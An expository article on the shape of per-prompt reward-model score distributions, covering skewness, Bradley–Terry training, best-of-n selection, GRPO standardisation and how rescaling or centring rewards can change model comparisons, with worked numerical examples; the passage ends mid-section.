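# Skewed Reward Distributions Within a Single Prompt and Their Effect on Reward-Based Selection

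## Scoring many answers to the same prompt

A large language model writes its answer to a prompt one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually give different answers, and a few thousand runs give answers ranging from poor to very good. Developers score these answers automatically, then either keep the best one or train the model to produce more like it.

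The score often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The scores for many answers to one prompt form a distribution, which can be skewed, with a few answers scoring far below the rest or a few scoring far above.

The reference policy is the model that generates the answers, before any selection or further training. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions are answers.) The per-prompt reward distribution is the distribution of scores over answers sampled from the reference policy for a single prompt. It depends on the prompt, the policy, the sampling settings and the reward model.

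It takes many answers to the same prompt to see the shape of its reward distribution. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, all generated by one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Most earlier work on the distribution of reward scores had one or two answers per prompt and studied other questions.

### Where the scores come from

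Reward models usually learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to grade one answer on an absolute scale. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe. Annotators see a prompt x with two answers and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. The developer takes a copy of a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for each answer y, and trains it to predict the annotators' choices.

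The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The difference r₁ − r₂ equals the logarithm of the odds that y₁ wins. If y₁ leads by 1 point, it has a 73% chance of winning; if it leads by 2 points, it has an 88% chance; and if the scores are equal, it has a 50% chance. Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over the data, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

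This formula depends only on the differences between scores within a prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. The comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores, and answers to different prompts that both score 3 may not be equally good.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lower-scoring answer can still be preferred. Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels from this model, using a large reward model's scores for pairs of answers to the same prompt. In 33.6% of the pairs, the label favored the lower-scoring answer. Evidently, many pairs of answers to the same prompt have similar scores.

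### Per-prompt, pooled and margin distributions

A histogram labelled "distribution of rewards" can plot different things, and two studies from 2024 show how easily readers could confuse them.

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, a benchmark of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. They plotted the scores that various reward models gave to all these answers together. Few of the models produced a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, fewer had one centred on zero, and none of those tested had both. These are pooled distributions, because they mix scores from many prompts. With two answers per prompt, the data could not have shown a per-prompt shape anyway. The answers were also not samples from one policy: in one subset the chosen answers came from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and in the coding subsets working programs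 stood against buggy ones. (The violin plots in the same paper show neither kind of reward distribution. They show how accuracy varied across 42 reward models.)

Pooling scores across prompts can create skew that no single prompt has. Suppose two prompts each have the scores −1, 0 and 1, and a third has 5, 6 and 7. Each set is symmetric, but the nine scores together have a long upper tail, with a skewness (defined below) of about 0.63. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of each prompt's scores, so the third prompt's high scores might reflect nothing about its answers. Pooling can also hide skew when different prompts' scores are skewed in opposite directions.

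In the other study, *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) calculated a margin for each pair by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. The average margin was above zero for every reward model they examined, but a notable share of margins were below zero, which means that the model ranked those pairs against the annotator. Their best model, with an accuracy of 72%, did so for about 28% of pairs. All the margin distributions were positively skewed, which Qin, Feng and Yang interpreted as a sign that a model separates answers well.

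The skew of the margins carries little information about the scores for any one prompt. If two answers are drawn at random from the same distribution and their scores are subtracted in random order, the differences are symmetric around zero, however skewed the scores are. If the lower score is always subtracted from the higher, as happens when the reward model agrees with every label, the differences can't be negative, which gives them a long upper tail. Gaussian scores, which have no skew, give margins with a skewness just below 1. Exponentially distributed scores have a skewness of 2 and their mirror image has a skewness of −2, but both give margins with a skewness of 2. So even the direction of the per-prompt skew can't be recovered from the margins, and positive margin skewness is weak evidence of a good reward model. From here on, "reward distribution" means the distribution of scores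 for a single prompt.

### Describing the shape of ten scores

Suppose a model gives ten answers to one prompt and a reward model scores them, rounded to whole numbers, at −4, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The mean score is 10/10 = 1. The calculations that follow use each score's deviation from this mean.

| Score | Number of answers | Deviation | Squared | Cubed | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
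| −4 | 1 | −5 | 25 | −125 | 625 |
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average over the ten answers | | 0 | 4 | −10.8 | 66.4 |

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared deviation, here √4 = 2. Skewness is the average cubed deviation divided by the cube of the standard deviation, here −10.8/8 = −1.35. Cubing keeps the sign and magnifies large deviations, so negative skewness generally indicates a long lower tail and positive skewness a long upper one. Symmetric distributions have zero skewness, but some asymmetric distributions do too.

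Excess kurtosis uses the fourth power in the same way and then subtracts 3, the value for a Gaussian, which gives 66.4/16 − 3 = 1.15. The fourth power removes the sign, so extreme values on either side raise excess kurtosis, and it can't be used to tell which side they are on.

One bad answer, with a score of −4, accounts for most of this. It contributes −125 to the cubed column's total of −108, and 625 to the last column's total of 664. Without that answer, the skewness of the other nine is only about −0.34. Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to estimate a prompt's skewness. For samples of ten from a Gaussian, skewness varies around zero with a standard deviation of almost 0.6, compared with under 0.03 for samples of 8,192.

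L-skewness measures skew without cubing deviations, so extreme scores affect it less. It is negative when, among three answers drawn at random, the middle score is on average further from the lowest than from the highest. It equals one third of the average of (highest − 2 × middle + lowest), divided by half the average gap between the scores of two random answers. It lies between −1 and 1, and the standard sample estimate for the ten scores is −0.36.

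Tail weight, which describes how slowly the probability of extreme scores falls off away from the centre, is separate from skewness. A Gaussian produces a value more than four standard deviations above its mean about once in 32,000 draws. A Laplace distribution, formed by placing two exponential distributions back to back, produces one about once in 570 draws. Both are symmetric and so have zero skewness. Conversely, scores limited to the range 0 to 1 may be strongly skewed but have no tail beyond 1. This matters because selecting the best answers depends on the upper tail, while a skewness of −1.35 may come almost entirely from the lower tail.

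Skewness does not depend on the units of the score. Replace every score r by a·r + b, with a greater than zero. The constant b shifts the mean by the same amount and drops out of every deviation. The factor a multiplies each deviation, so the average cubed deviation grows by a³, and so does the cube of the standard deviation. The ratio stays the same. This is convenient, since reward models differ in scale and their level for each prompt is arbitrary. (Multiplication does change the preferences that the Bradley–Terry model predicts: doubling the scores turns a 73% chance of winning into 88%.)

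Other transformations can change skewness even if they preserve the ranking of the answers, because skewness depends on the reward model's scores themselves, not only on their order. Raising the worst score in the example from −4 to −1 keeps the answers in the same order but changes the skewness from −1.35 to about −0.31.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest method is best-of-n, which samples n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. This needs no further training of the language model, but the model must generate n answers for every one delivered.

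Exponential tilting multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and a larger β moves more probability towards the highest-scoring answers.

Both methods move the distribution of answers away from the reference policy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability, taken over answers from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, if the reference policy gave an answer a tenth of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Exponential tilting is the ideal solution to a common training objective, maximising average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence.

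Group-standardised training updates the model itself. The best-known example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one prompt and converts each reward to a standardised score, or z-score, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the score. In the example above, the two best answers would each get +1 and the worst −2.5.

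All of these methods use a proxy reward, a number that only approximates true quality, meaning what the developer wants. Researchers measure true quality with correctness checks, human ratings or a stronger "gold" reward model. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators, and trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. This makes true quality easy to measure, but it assumes that the large model's judgement is right. Every prompt then has two reward distributions over the same answers, one of proxy scores and one of gold scores, and their shapes can differ. An answer can also be at the top of the proxy distribution because the proxy overrates it.

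A second prompt has ten scores that are the mirror image of the first set: −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 6. The mean is still 1, the standard deviation 2 and the excess kurtosis 1.15, but the skewness is +1.35 instead of −1.35. Keeping the best of the ten answers gains 2 points over the mean on the first prompt and 5 points on the second. In group-standardised training, the largest single push is away from one bad answer on the first prompt and towards one good answer on the second. Someone who knew only the mean and standard deviation would expect the same results from both prompts. The example does not show how often real prompts differ in this way, how much the difference changes the result of selection in practice, or whether the answer that scored 6 is really that good.

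## Measured shapes of per-prompt rewards and their causes

Researchers have scored enough answers to some prompts to see the shape of each prompt's reward distribution in detail. Few of these distributions are exactly Gaussian. The clearest departures are long lower tails, though their causes are less certain.

### Histograms for single prompts

Aouad and colleagues plotted scores from their gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, for four of their 128 test prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. The prompts concerned scrolling in AutoHotkey (a scripting tool for Windows), a modal-logic agent, topics for motivational stories, and questions for a railway recruitment exam. They chose these prompts by topic and question number without looking at the rewards, so they could not have deliberately picked the most skewed cases.

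All four distributions had negative skewness, ranging from −0.22 to −0.75. The distribution for the creative-writing prompt was the most skewed and also had an excess kurtosis of 1.19, so its tails were heavier than a Gaussian's. The theory in the same paper assumes Gaussian rewards, so these results count against its own simplifying assumption.

They also drew a normal Q–Q plot for each prompt. They standardised the scores, sorted them, and plotted each one against the value a Gaussian would have at the same rank. For example, the lowest of 8,192 Gaussian scores should be about 3.8 standard deviations below the mean. Gaussian scores would fall close to a straight diagonal line, but the real scores deviated from it, especially in the tails. Standardising had already matched the mean and standard deviation, so only a difference in shape could explain the deviation.

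Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, reported a different shape, in which the scores form two clusters. They used an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu3-8B-SFT, to generate 1,024 answers to each of nine random prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and scored the answers with the matching Tülu 3 reward model. For each prompt, they fitted a mixture of two Gaussians, each with its own mean, standard deviation and share of the answers. They reported two clusters for all three reward models they used, but plotted the scores from only one model.

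A fit like this is weaker evidence of two clusters than it looks, because a two-component fit will normally find two components even in a single skewed hump. A mixture also doesn't necessarily have two peaks. If the components have equal shares and equal standard deviations, a second peak appears only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Faria and Smith gave no skewness values, and a mixture can be skewed either way, so their result neither supports nor contradicts the negative skewness in the other four prompts.

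*BEACON* (2025), which presents a method for deciding when to stop sampling answers, includes reward histograms for two questions. One looks roughly Gaussian, which the paper treats as the common case. The other has mostly high scores and a few much lower ones, which the paper says happens occasionally. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Aouad and colleagues finding negative skewness in all four of their prompts, because a distribution with a skewness of −0.22 looks close to Gaussian by eye. Both studies used 70-billion-parameter reward models from the Nemotron family, so they are not fully independent evidence of a long lower tail.

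*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) provides two more histograms, one for each of two partial answers to a problem from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote the answers, and a Skywork reward model supplied 5,000 scores for each starting point. The main body of the distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail, on which best-of-n depends, was close to a Gaussian tail.

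The largest collection of scores is in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), which covers 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Max-stable distributions fitted the scores reasonably well under the Anderson–Darling test, which compares a sample with a candidate distribution and gives extra weight to the tails. In a max-stable distribution, the highest of several draws follows the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. These distributions can be skewed in either direction, so the fit doesn't show which way the scores are skewed.

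### Successes and failures

A prompt whose answers either succeed or fail can have a skewed reward distribution because one outcome is rarer than the other. The clearest case is a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, which is often used in mathematics and programming.

Let p be the probability of a correct answer. The mean reward is p, so a correct answer deviates from it by 1 − p and an incorrect one by −p. The average squared deviation is

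p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

and the average cubed deviation is

p(1 − p)³ − (1 − p)p³ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

Dividing the second by the first raised to the power 3/2 gives

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)).

At a success rate of p = 0.9, the skewness is −0.8/0.3 = −2.67, because the failures form a small group far below the mean. At p = 0.5 it is zero, and at p = 0.1 it is +2.67. For pass/fail rewards, skewness is therefore another measure of how hard the prompt is for the model. If training raises the model's success rate on a prompt from 10% to 90%, the skewness changes from +2.67 to −2.67 even though the scoring rule stays the same.

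Scores from a reward model also vary among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Suppose both groups are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the mean of the correct group is higher by δ. The skewness becomes

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)δ³ / (σ² + p(1 − p)δ²)^(3/2),

which reduces to the pass/fail formula when σ = 0. The last column of the table uses δ = 3σ.

| Share of correct answers | Skewness, pass/fail reward | Skewness, two Gaussian groups |
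|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9.85 | +0.23 |
| 10% | +2.67 | +0.80 |
| 25% | +1.15 | +0.57 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −1.15 | −0.57 |
| 90% | −2.67 | −0.80 |
| 99% | −9.85 | −0.23 |

Variation within the groups greatly reduces the skewness, especially when one group is very rare. Rewards for a hard prompt with 1% correct answers would have a skewness of only 0.23, even though those answers might be the only ones worth selecting.

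All this follows from arithmetic when rewards are pass/fail, but for a learned reward model it depends on how much the scores of correct and incorrect answers differ. In *BEACON*, correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones, and the scores in each group were roughly Gaussian. But these histograms pool many questions. Correct answers come disproportionately from easy questions, so if the reward model scores all answers to easy questions higher, the pooled gap will exaggerate the gap within a question.

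*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found that the scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same GSM8K prompts overlapped substantially, with a non-trivial share of correct answers scoring lower than incorrect ones. To get clean test pairs, the researchers had to keep only those in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher. With a reward model like that, correctness alone wouldn't separate a prompt's rewards into two distinct clusters.

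The two groups may also differ in spread. In most of the settings in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, incorrect answers had the larger variance, perhaps because there are more ways to be wrong than right. If this also holds within single prompts, it makes skewness more negative. With different standard deviations, the average cubed deviation gains an extra term,

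3p(1 − p)δ(σ²_correct − σ²_incorrect),

which is negative when incorrect answers are more spread out. Suppose half the answers are correct, their mean score is 2 points higher, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones. The skewness is then −0.44, although neither group is rare and each is symmetric.

### Where two clusters might come from

Faria and Smith suspected that the two clusters in their histograms come from Bradley–Terry training, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart, but they did not test this. In ordinary preference data, each label compares two answers, so a middling answer can win one comparison and lose another. If quality varies continuously, the scores that best fit such data do too, and the loss does not require them to form two groups.

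The explanation is more plausible for a reward model trained on pairs in which the chosen answer is always correct and the rejected one always incorrect, as Faria and Smith's mathematics model was. The loss then keeps falling as the rewards for correct and incorrect answers move further apart, so one would expect two clusters. But their published histograms came from the general Tülu 3 reward model. Since GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, correctness could have produced the clusters there too. Labelling each answer as correct or incorrect would show whether the clusters match correctness, and scoring the same answers with a model trained on numerical ratings would show whether the Bradley–Terry loss matters.

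They also suggested that each cluster is Gaussian because of the central limit theorem, since a neural network adds up a very large number of terms. But the theorem requires that the terms not be strongly dependent, and the terms inside a network depend heavily on one another. Aouad and colleagues also used a large neural network, with 70 billion parameters, and its scores were visibly non-Gaussian.

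Prompts without a right answer may also produce mixtures of responses. A request for a story might get some complete stories, some outlines and some refusals, each with its own typical score. This would skew the distribution in the same way as a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, and the sign of the skew would depend on the groups' sizes, means and spreads. This conjecture is reasonable, but histograms of the scores alone can't confirm it.

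### A minority of failed answers

The long lower tails could come from answers that went badly wrong. A histogram in *BEACON* shows a few very low scores, which fits this account, but it does not show what was wrong with those answers. When a new score falls below the 1% point of the distribution it predicts, *BEACON* replaces that score with its current estimate of the mean. This stops a few bad answers from inflating the estimated spread and leaves high scores unchanged.

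Aouad and colleagues used two sampling settings that could each cause such failures and so produce a minority of low scores. They sampled at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely words, so the model would occasionally pick a word that could spoil the rest of the answer. They also stopped generation at 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), which would leave any longer answer unfinished. Recomputing the skewness without the unfinished answers, or sampling again with unlikely words excluded, would show how much of the skewness each setting explains.

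If 10% of answers fail and score 3 standard deviations lower on average, as in the table above, the skewness is −0.80 and the excess kurtosis is 1.02, close to the −0.75 and 1.19 measured for the most skewed of the four prompts. But a distribution with a single smooth peak can fit about as well. A gamma distribution (which has one peak and a long upper tail), flipped and given a skewness of −0.75, has an excess kurtosis of 0.84. Skewness and kurtosis are therefore not enough to tell a distinct group of failures from a gradual decline in quality.

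### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found skewness of the opposite sign. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Over the tokens shared by all the models, skewness was positive in all ten, from 0.07 to 1.76.

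Most tokens are terrible answers to this question, since the vocabularies include word fragments, pieces of code, emoji and blank space. In one of the smaller reward models, with 3 billion parameters, the top answer, "freedom", scored roughly 6 standard deviations above the mean, while the worst, a piece of code, scored only about 3 below. The score distributions also had a long upper tail when the question asked for the worst thing ever, although words with negative meanings then tended to score higher. The skew therefore probably arises because few tokens fit any given question, not simply because cheerful words score well.

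These distributions give every token equal weight. A per-prompt reward distribution instead weights each answer by how often the reference policy produces it, which can reverse the sign of the skewness. Suppose 1% of tokens are good answers worth 1 point each, and the rest are worth nothing. Counting each token once gives a skewness of +9.85. If a language model picks a good token 95% of the time, its sampled answers have a skewness of −4.13 with the same reward model and scores, because bad answers are now the rare ones.

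Whether the sign would reverse for these ten reward models depends on the policy. Christian and colleagues found that the tokens fine-tuned language models were most likely to produce were often common words like "The" and "A", not the tokens with the highest rewards, though they noted that a differently worded prompt might have given more comparable answers. Weighting their token scores by a language model's probabilities would show whether the sign reverses for one-word answers, but not for whole paragraphs.

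They suggested that positive skew may suit a reward model, because training raises the average reward and so depends most on distinguishing between good answers. That argument concerns answers the policy might come to give, but a uniform sweep of the vocabulary includes many it would almost never produce. The result therefore can't be used to predict the skewness of rewards across a few thousand sampled answers.

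### Ceilings and changes of scale

Scores might also cluster near the highest score that an answer to the prompt can achieve. Suppose a reward model starts from a maximum score and subtracts one point for each flaw. If flaws occur independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the reward has skewness −1/√λ, where λ is the average number of flaws per answer. An average of four flaws gives −0.5. The range that Aouad and colleagues measured, −0.22 to −0.75, would correspond to between about 21 and 2 flaws per answer. If the model instead started from a minimum score and added a point for each merit, the skewness would be positive.

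In this model, a ceiling can produce skewness of about the right size without a separate group of failures, but real reward models may not score this way. A learned reward usually has no fixed maximum, so a ceiling would have to come from the prompt. For instance, a simple factual question leaves little room for an answer to be better than correct and clear.

Rescaling rewards can skew them by creating a ceiling where there was none. Some methods use rewards between 0 and 1. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), for example, assumes proxy rewards in this range. One way to map scores to this range is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), which squeezes large scores together near 1 and very low ones together near 0. Three equally likely scores of 1, 2 and 3 have no skew, but the function turns them into about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, which have a skewness of −0.40. Scores of −3, −2 and −1 would become skewed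 by the same amount in the other direction. In these examples, the skew is certain to come from the choice of scale, so it adds no information about the answers.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that best-of-n gives the same results after any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so skew from a change of scale does not affect it. Such skew can affect exponential tilting and standardised scores, which use the distances between rewards as well as their order.

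Rounding also changes the scores, but it matters less for skewness. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the 16-bit number format bfloat16 left on average only 6–40% distinct values among the scores for one prompt, depending on the configuration. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 values are 1/16 apart. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, this rounding increases the variance by about 0.03% and has almost no effect on skewness, but it produces many ties, including ties for the highest score.

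### How precisely skewness can be estimated

For n answers with Gaussian scores, the standard error of skewness is about √(6/n), or 0.08 for 1,024 answers and 0.22 for 120. Aouad and colleagues used 8,192 answers, which gives a standard error of 0.03, so their smallest value, −0.22, is about eight standard errors from zero. With only 120 answers, it would have been one standard error from zero, too close to tell which way the distribution is skewed.

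The actual standard error can be larger, because the formula assumes Gaussian rewards and that assumption is in doubt. For pass/fail rewards the standard error is approximately 1/(2p(1 − p)√n), which at p = 0.9 and n = 120 is 0.51, more than twice the Gaussian figure. A single extreme answer also affects the skewness less in a large sample. An answer k standard deviations below the mean contributes −k³/n to the skewness, which for k = 5 is about −1 with 120 answers and −0.015 with 8,192.

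The size of a sample also limits its skewness, which can't exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1) in absolute value for n scores. The skewness reaches this limit when one score differs from all the others and the others are equal. (This is the pass/fail formula with p = 1/n.) For eight answers the limit is 2.27, so a sample of eight pass/fail rewards can't reach the true skewness of 2.67 for a prompt with a 10% success rate. In 43% of such samples, all eight answers fail, so the standard deviation is zero and the skewness is undefined. Some statistics packages apply a small-sample correction, which raises the limit to √8, or 2.83, but adds no information.

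Tail weight is harder to estimate because it depends on the few most extreme scores. *Best-of-Tails* estimates it for each prompt from either the top 5–10% of candidates or about the top √n. With 120 candidates, that is 6 to 12 scores. Noise can be mistaken for a heavy tail, so *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) sets out a protocol for diagnosing false positives.

Scoring more answers to the same prompt doesn't show how far the result applies to other prompts and models. If half of all prompts had positive skewness, four random prompts would all have negative skewness one time in sixteen. The histograms described above cover only 17 distributions: four from Aouad and colleagues, nine from Faria and Smith, two from *BEACON*, and two for partial answers to one competition problem. Nine of the 17 are for grade-school math, and most of the answers came from small open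 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

Broader surveys have examined only specific aspects of shape. The tests on 2,878 pairings of problems and models assessed the fit of max-stable distributions. *AdaBoN* (2025) plotted skewness across whole sets of prompts and found negative skewness for the vast majority of prompts with one pairing of a policy and a reward model. When two other reward models scored the same policy, the distributions were much less skewed to the left. Negative skewness is therefore common in at least some settings, but its size depends on the reward model.

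## Comparing mean gaps and standardised scores when rewards are skewed

Developers often compare two language models by giving both the same prompts, scoring the answers with one reward model, and subtracting one model's average score from the other's. This difference, the mean gap, can be misleading when a few answers score far below the rest.

### The same mean gap from rare failures and from a uniform decline

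Suppose model B's rewards for a prompt are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A's rewards are the same, except that 5% of its answers fail and score −10. The failures lower A's mean to 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, so the mean gap is 0.5. They also raise A's standard deviation to about 2.39 and give its rewards a skewness of about −3.0.

Model C never fails, but all its answers are slightly worse. Its rewards are Gaussian with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, so its mean is also 0.5 below B's.

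If one answer is drawn at random from each model, B beats C 64% of the time. B beats A whenever A fails and half the time otherwise, or 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5% of the time. A common shortcut for estimating this figure is to divide the mean gap by the standard deviation of the difference between two random answers, √(1² + 2.39²) ≈ 2.59, and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution. For A and B this gives about 58%, which makes B's lead over an even chance about three times its true size. The shortcut relies on the differences being Gaussian, but here most of their spread comes from the rare failures.

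The gap also depends on how developers will use the models. Under best-of-16, C's best answer still trails B's by 0.5 on average. A's best answer trails B's by only about 0.025, because on average 15.2 of A's 16 answers are ordinary, and the best of 15 is nearly as good as the best of 16. A's failures matter if a developer shows users a single answer, but they hardly matter under best-of-16, provided that the reward model reliably gives them low scores.

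Rare failures also make the mean gap hard to estimate. In a sample of 20 answers from A, there is a 36% chance that none fail, and A and B then look equally good. Each failure in the sample lowers A's average by about half a point.

### Standardised scores keep the skew

The mean gap is in the reward model's own units, so researchers often divide it by a standard deviation to get a standardised gap. With skewed rewards, the result depends heavily on which standard deviation they choose. Dividing by B's standard deviation gives 0.5, and dividing by A's gives 0.21. Cohen's d, the most common version, uses a pooled standard deviation, here about 1.83, and gives 0.27.

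Standardised gaps also change little when failures get worse, because worse failures increase the standard deviation as well as the gap. If A's failures scored −100 instead of −10, the mean gap would grow from 0.5 to 5, but Cohen's d would rise only from 0.27 to 0.32.

Standardising the reward of a single answer gives its z-score. In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used z-scores to train a model that writes prompts for other language models. Harder inputs earn lower rewards, which they said could bias and destabilise training, so they tried many prompts on each input and standardised the rewards separately for each input, much as GRPO standardises the rewards for each prompt.

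Standardising shifts and rescales each prompt's rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This does not change their skewness, so A's z-scores still have a skewness of −3.0 and B's still have a skewness of 0.

An answer that scores 2, two units above the centre of the ordinary answers, has a z-score of 2 under B's distribution but only (2 + 0.5)/2.39 ≈ 1.05 under A's. Its rank is almost the same in both, since it beats 97.7% of B's answers and 97.8% of A's. About one in 44 of B's answers has a z-score of at least 2, but only about one in 110,000 of A's does, because a z-score of 2 under A's distribution requires a reward of about 4.3.

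The same would be true if one model had these two reward distributions on two different prompts. Equal z-scores on two prompts therefore need not mean equal percentiles. Without knowing the shape, all one can say about a z-score of 2 is that at most 20% of answers score that high. (This bound is the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality.)

### The cost of subtracting each prompt's mean

Standardising also removes the prompt's average score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that this average carries useful information when developers select answers across prompts, for example to build a training set, even though Bradley–Terry training does not determine it.

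The researchers used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which human annotators rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four answers. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored all 1,512 answers, and the researchers kept the top 30% across all prompts. They then subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve separately generated answers to the same prompt, and selected the top 30% again.

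The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Answers selected by raw score had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for answers selected at random. For the worst-affected reward model, the subtraction removed about three-quarters of the gain over random selection.

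For that model, subtracting the mean replaced half of the selected answers. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. Since only half of the answers changed, the overall loss was half of this difference, or 0.33. After the subtraction, four good answers to one prompt score no higher on average than four poor answers to another, so some of the good answers are no longer selected.

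The three reward models trained on pairwise comparisons lost 0.15 to 0.33 points when their prompt averages were subtracted, while the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. The larger losses are surprising because the prompt averages of models trained on comparisons might be expected to be mostly noise, so that subtracting them would do little harm. Perhaps the features that make one answer better than another also differ between prompts, so a model trained on comparisons still learns something about absolute quality.

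Two other datasets gave similar results. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the share of selected answers that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On RoSE, a set of news summaries, the content scores of the selected summaries fell for five reward models and barely changed for the sixth. Two commercial models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected less helpful HelpSteer answers after the subtraction.

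The loss probably depends on how much answer quality really varies between prompts. In HelpSteer, about 26% of the variance in human ratings was between prompts. If there had been none, the prompt averages would have added no useful information. It is also unclear whether the loss matters for training. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on answers selected with and without the subtraction and detected no difference between the resulting models.

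The study tested centring, which is only the first half of standardising. It did not test division by the standard deviation or examine skewness, so its results give no basis for predicting whether prompts with skewed rewards lose more or less than others.

Each prompt's reward offset cancels in the mean gap between two models only if both answer the same prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski assigned different subsets of prompts to five language models in twenty ways, and each time ranked the models by average raw score. Depending on the reward model, between 0 and 12 of the twenty rankings differed from the ranking on the full set. Centring the scores did not clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a large judge model.

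### Rescaling can reverse a mean gap

The sign of a mean gap can depend on the scale. For example, model D always scores 0, while model E scores −3 with probability 0.3 and +1 otherwise. E's mean is −0.2, so D's mean is 0.2 higher.

If we now pass every score through the logistic function (the sigmoid), the scores stay in the same order. D's score becomes 0.5, while E's scores become 0.047 and 0.731, with a mean of 0.526, which puts E ahead of D.

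The reversal happens because the sigmoid shrinks E's large losses more than its small gains. E gains relative to D 70% of the time and loses 30% of the time, so it has the higher mean if its losses are less than 7/3 (about 2.33) times as large as its gains. The losses are 3 times as large on the raw scale, but only 1.96 times as large after the sigmoid.

Economists have the same problem with surveys that ask people to rate their happiness, because the distance between two ratings has no clear meaning. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) explains that the group with the higher mean keeps it under every increasing rescaling only if it has first-order stochastic dominance, meaning it is at least as likely as the other group to exceed every threshold. B meets this condition against A, apart from scores below −10, which B produces with a probability of about 10⁻²³. Neither D nor E dominates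 the other, because E is more likely than D to exceed 0.5 but less likely to exceed −1.

The condition can fail without skew. Two Gaussian distributions with different standard deviations always fail it, because the wider one produces more extreme values on both sides.

Rescaling can also change the results of statistical tests on real data. *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance* (2022) compared after-tax incomes in 1978 and 1986. Squaring the incomes, which preserves their order, changed the result of one dominance test from rejection to non-rejection at the 5% level. Tests that depend only on the order gave the same results before and after.

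### Do Bradley–Terry scores have a fixed scale?

One argument for the mean gap is that differences in reward, unlike differences in happiness ratings, have a defined meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they are the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to another, and applying a sigmoid to the rewards would lose this meaning. On this view, D's lead of 0.2 is the average log-odds in its favour.

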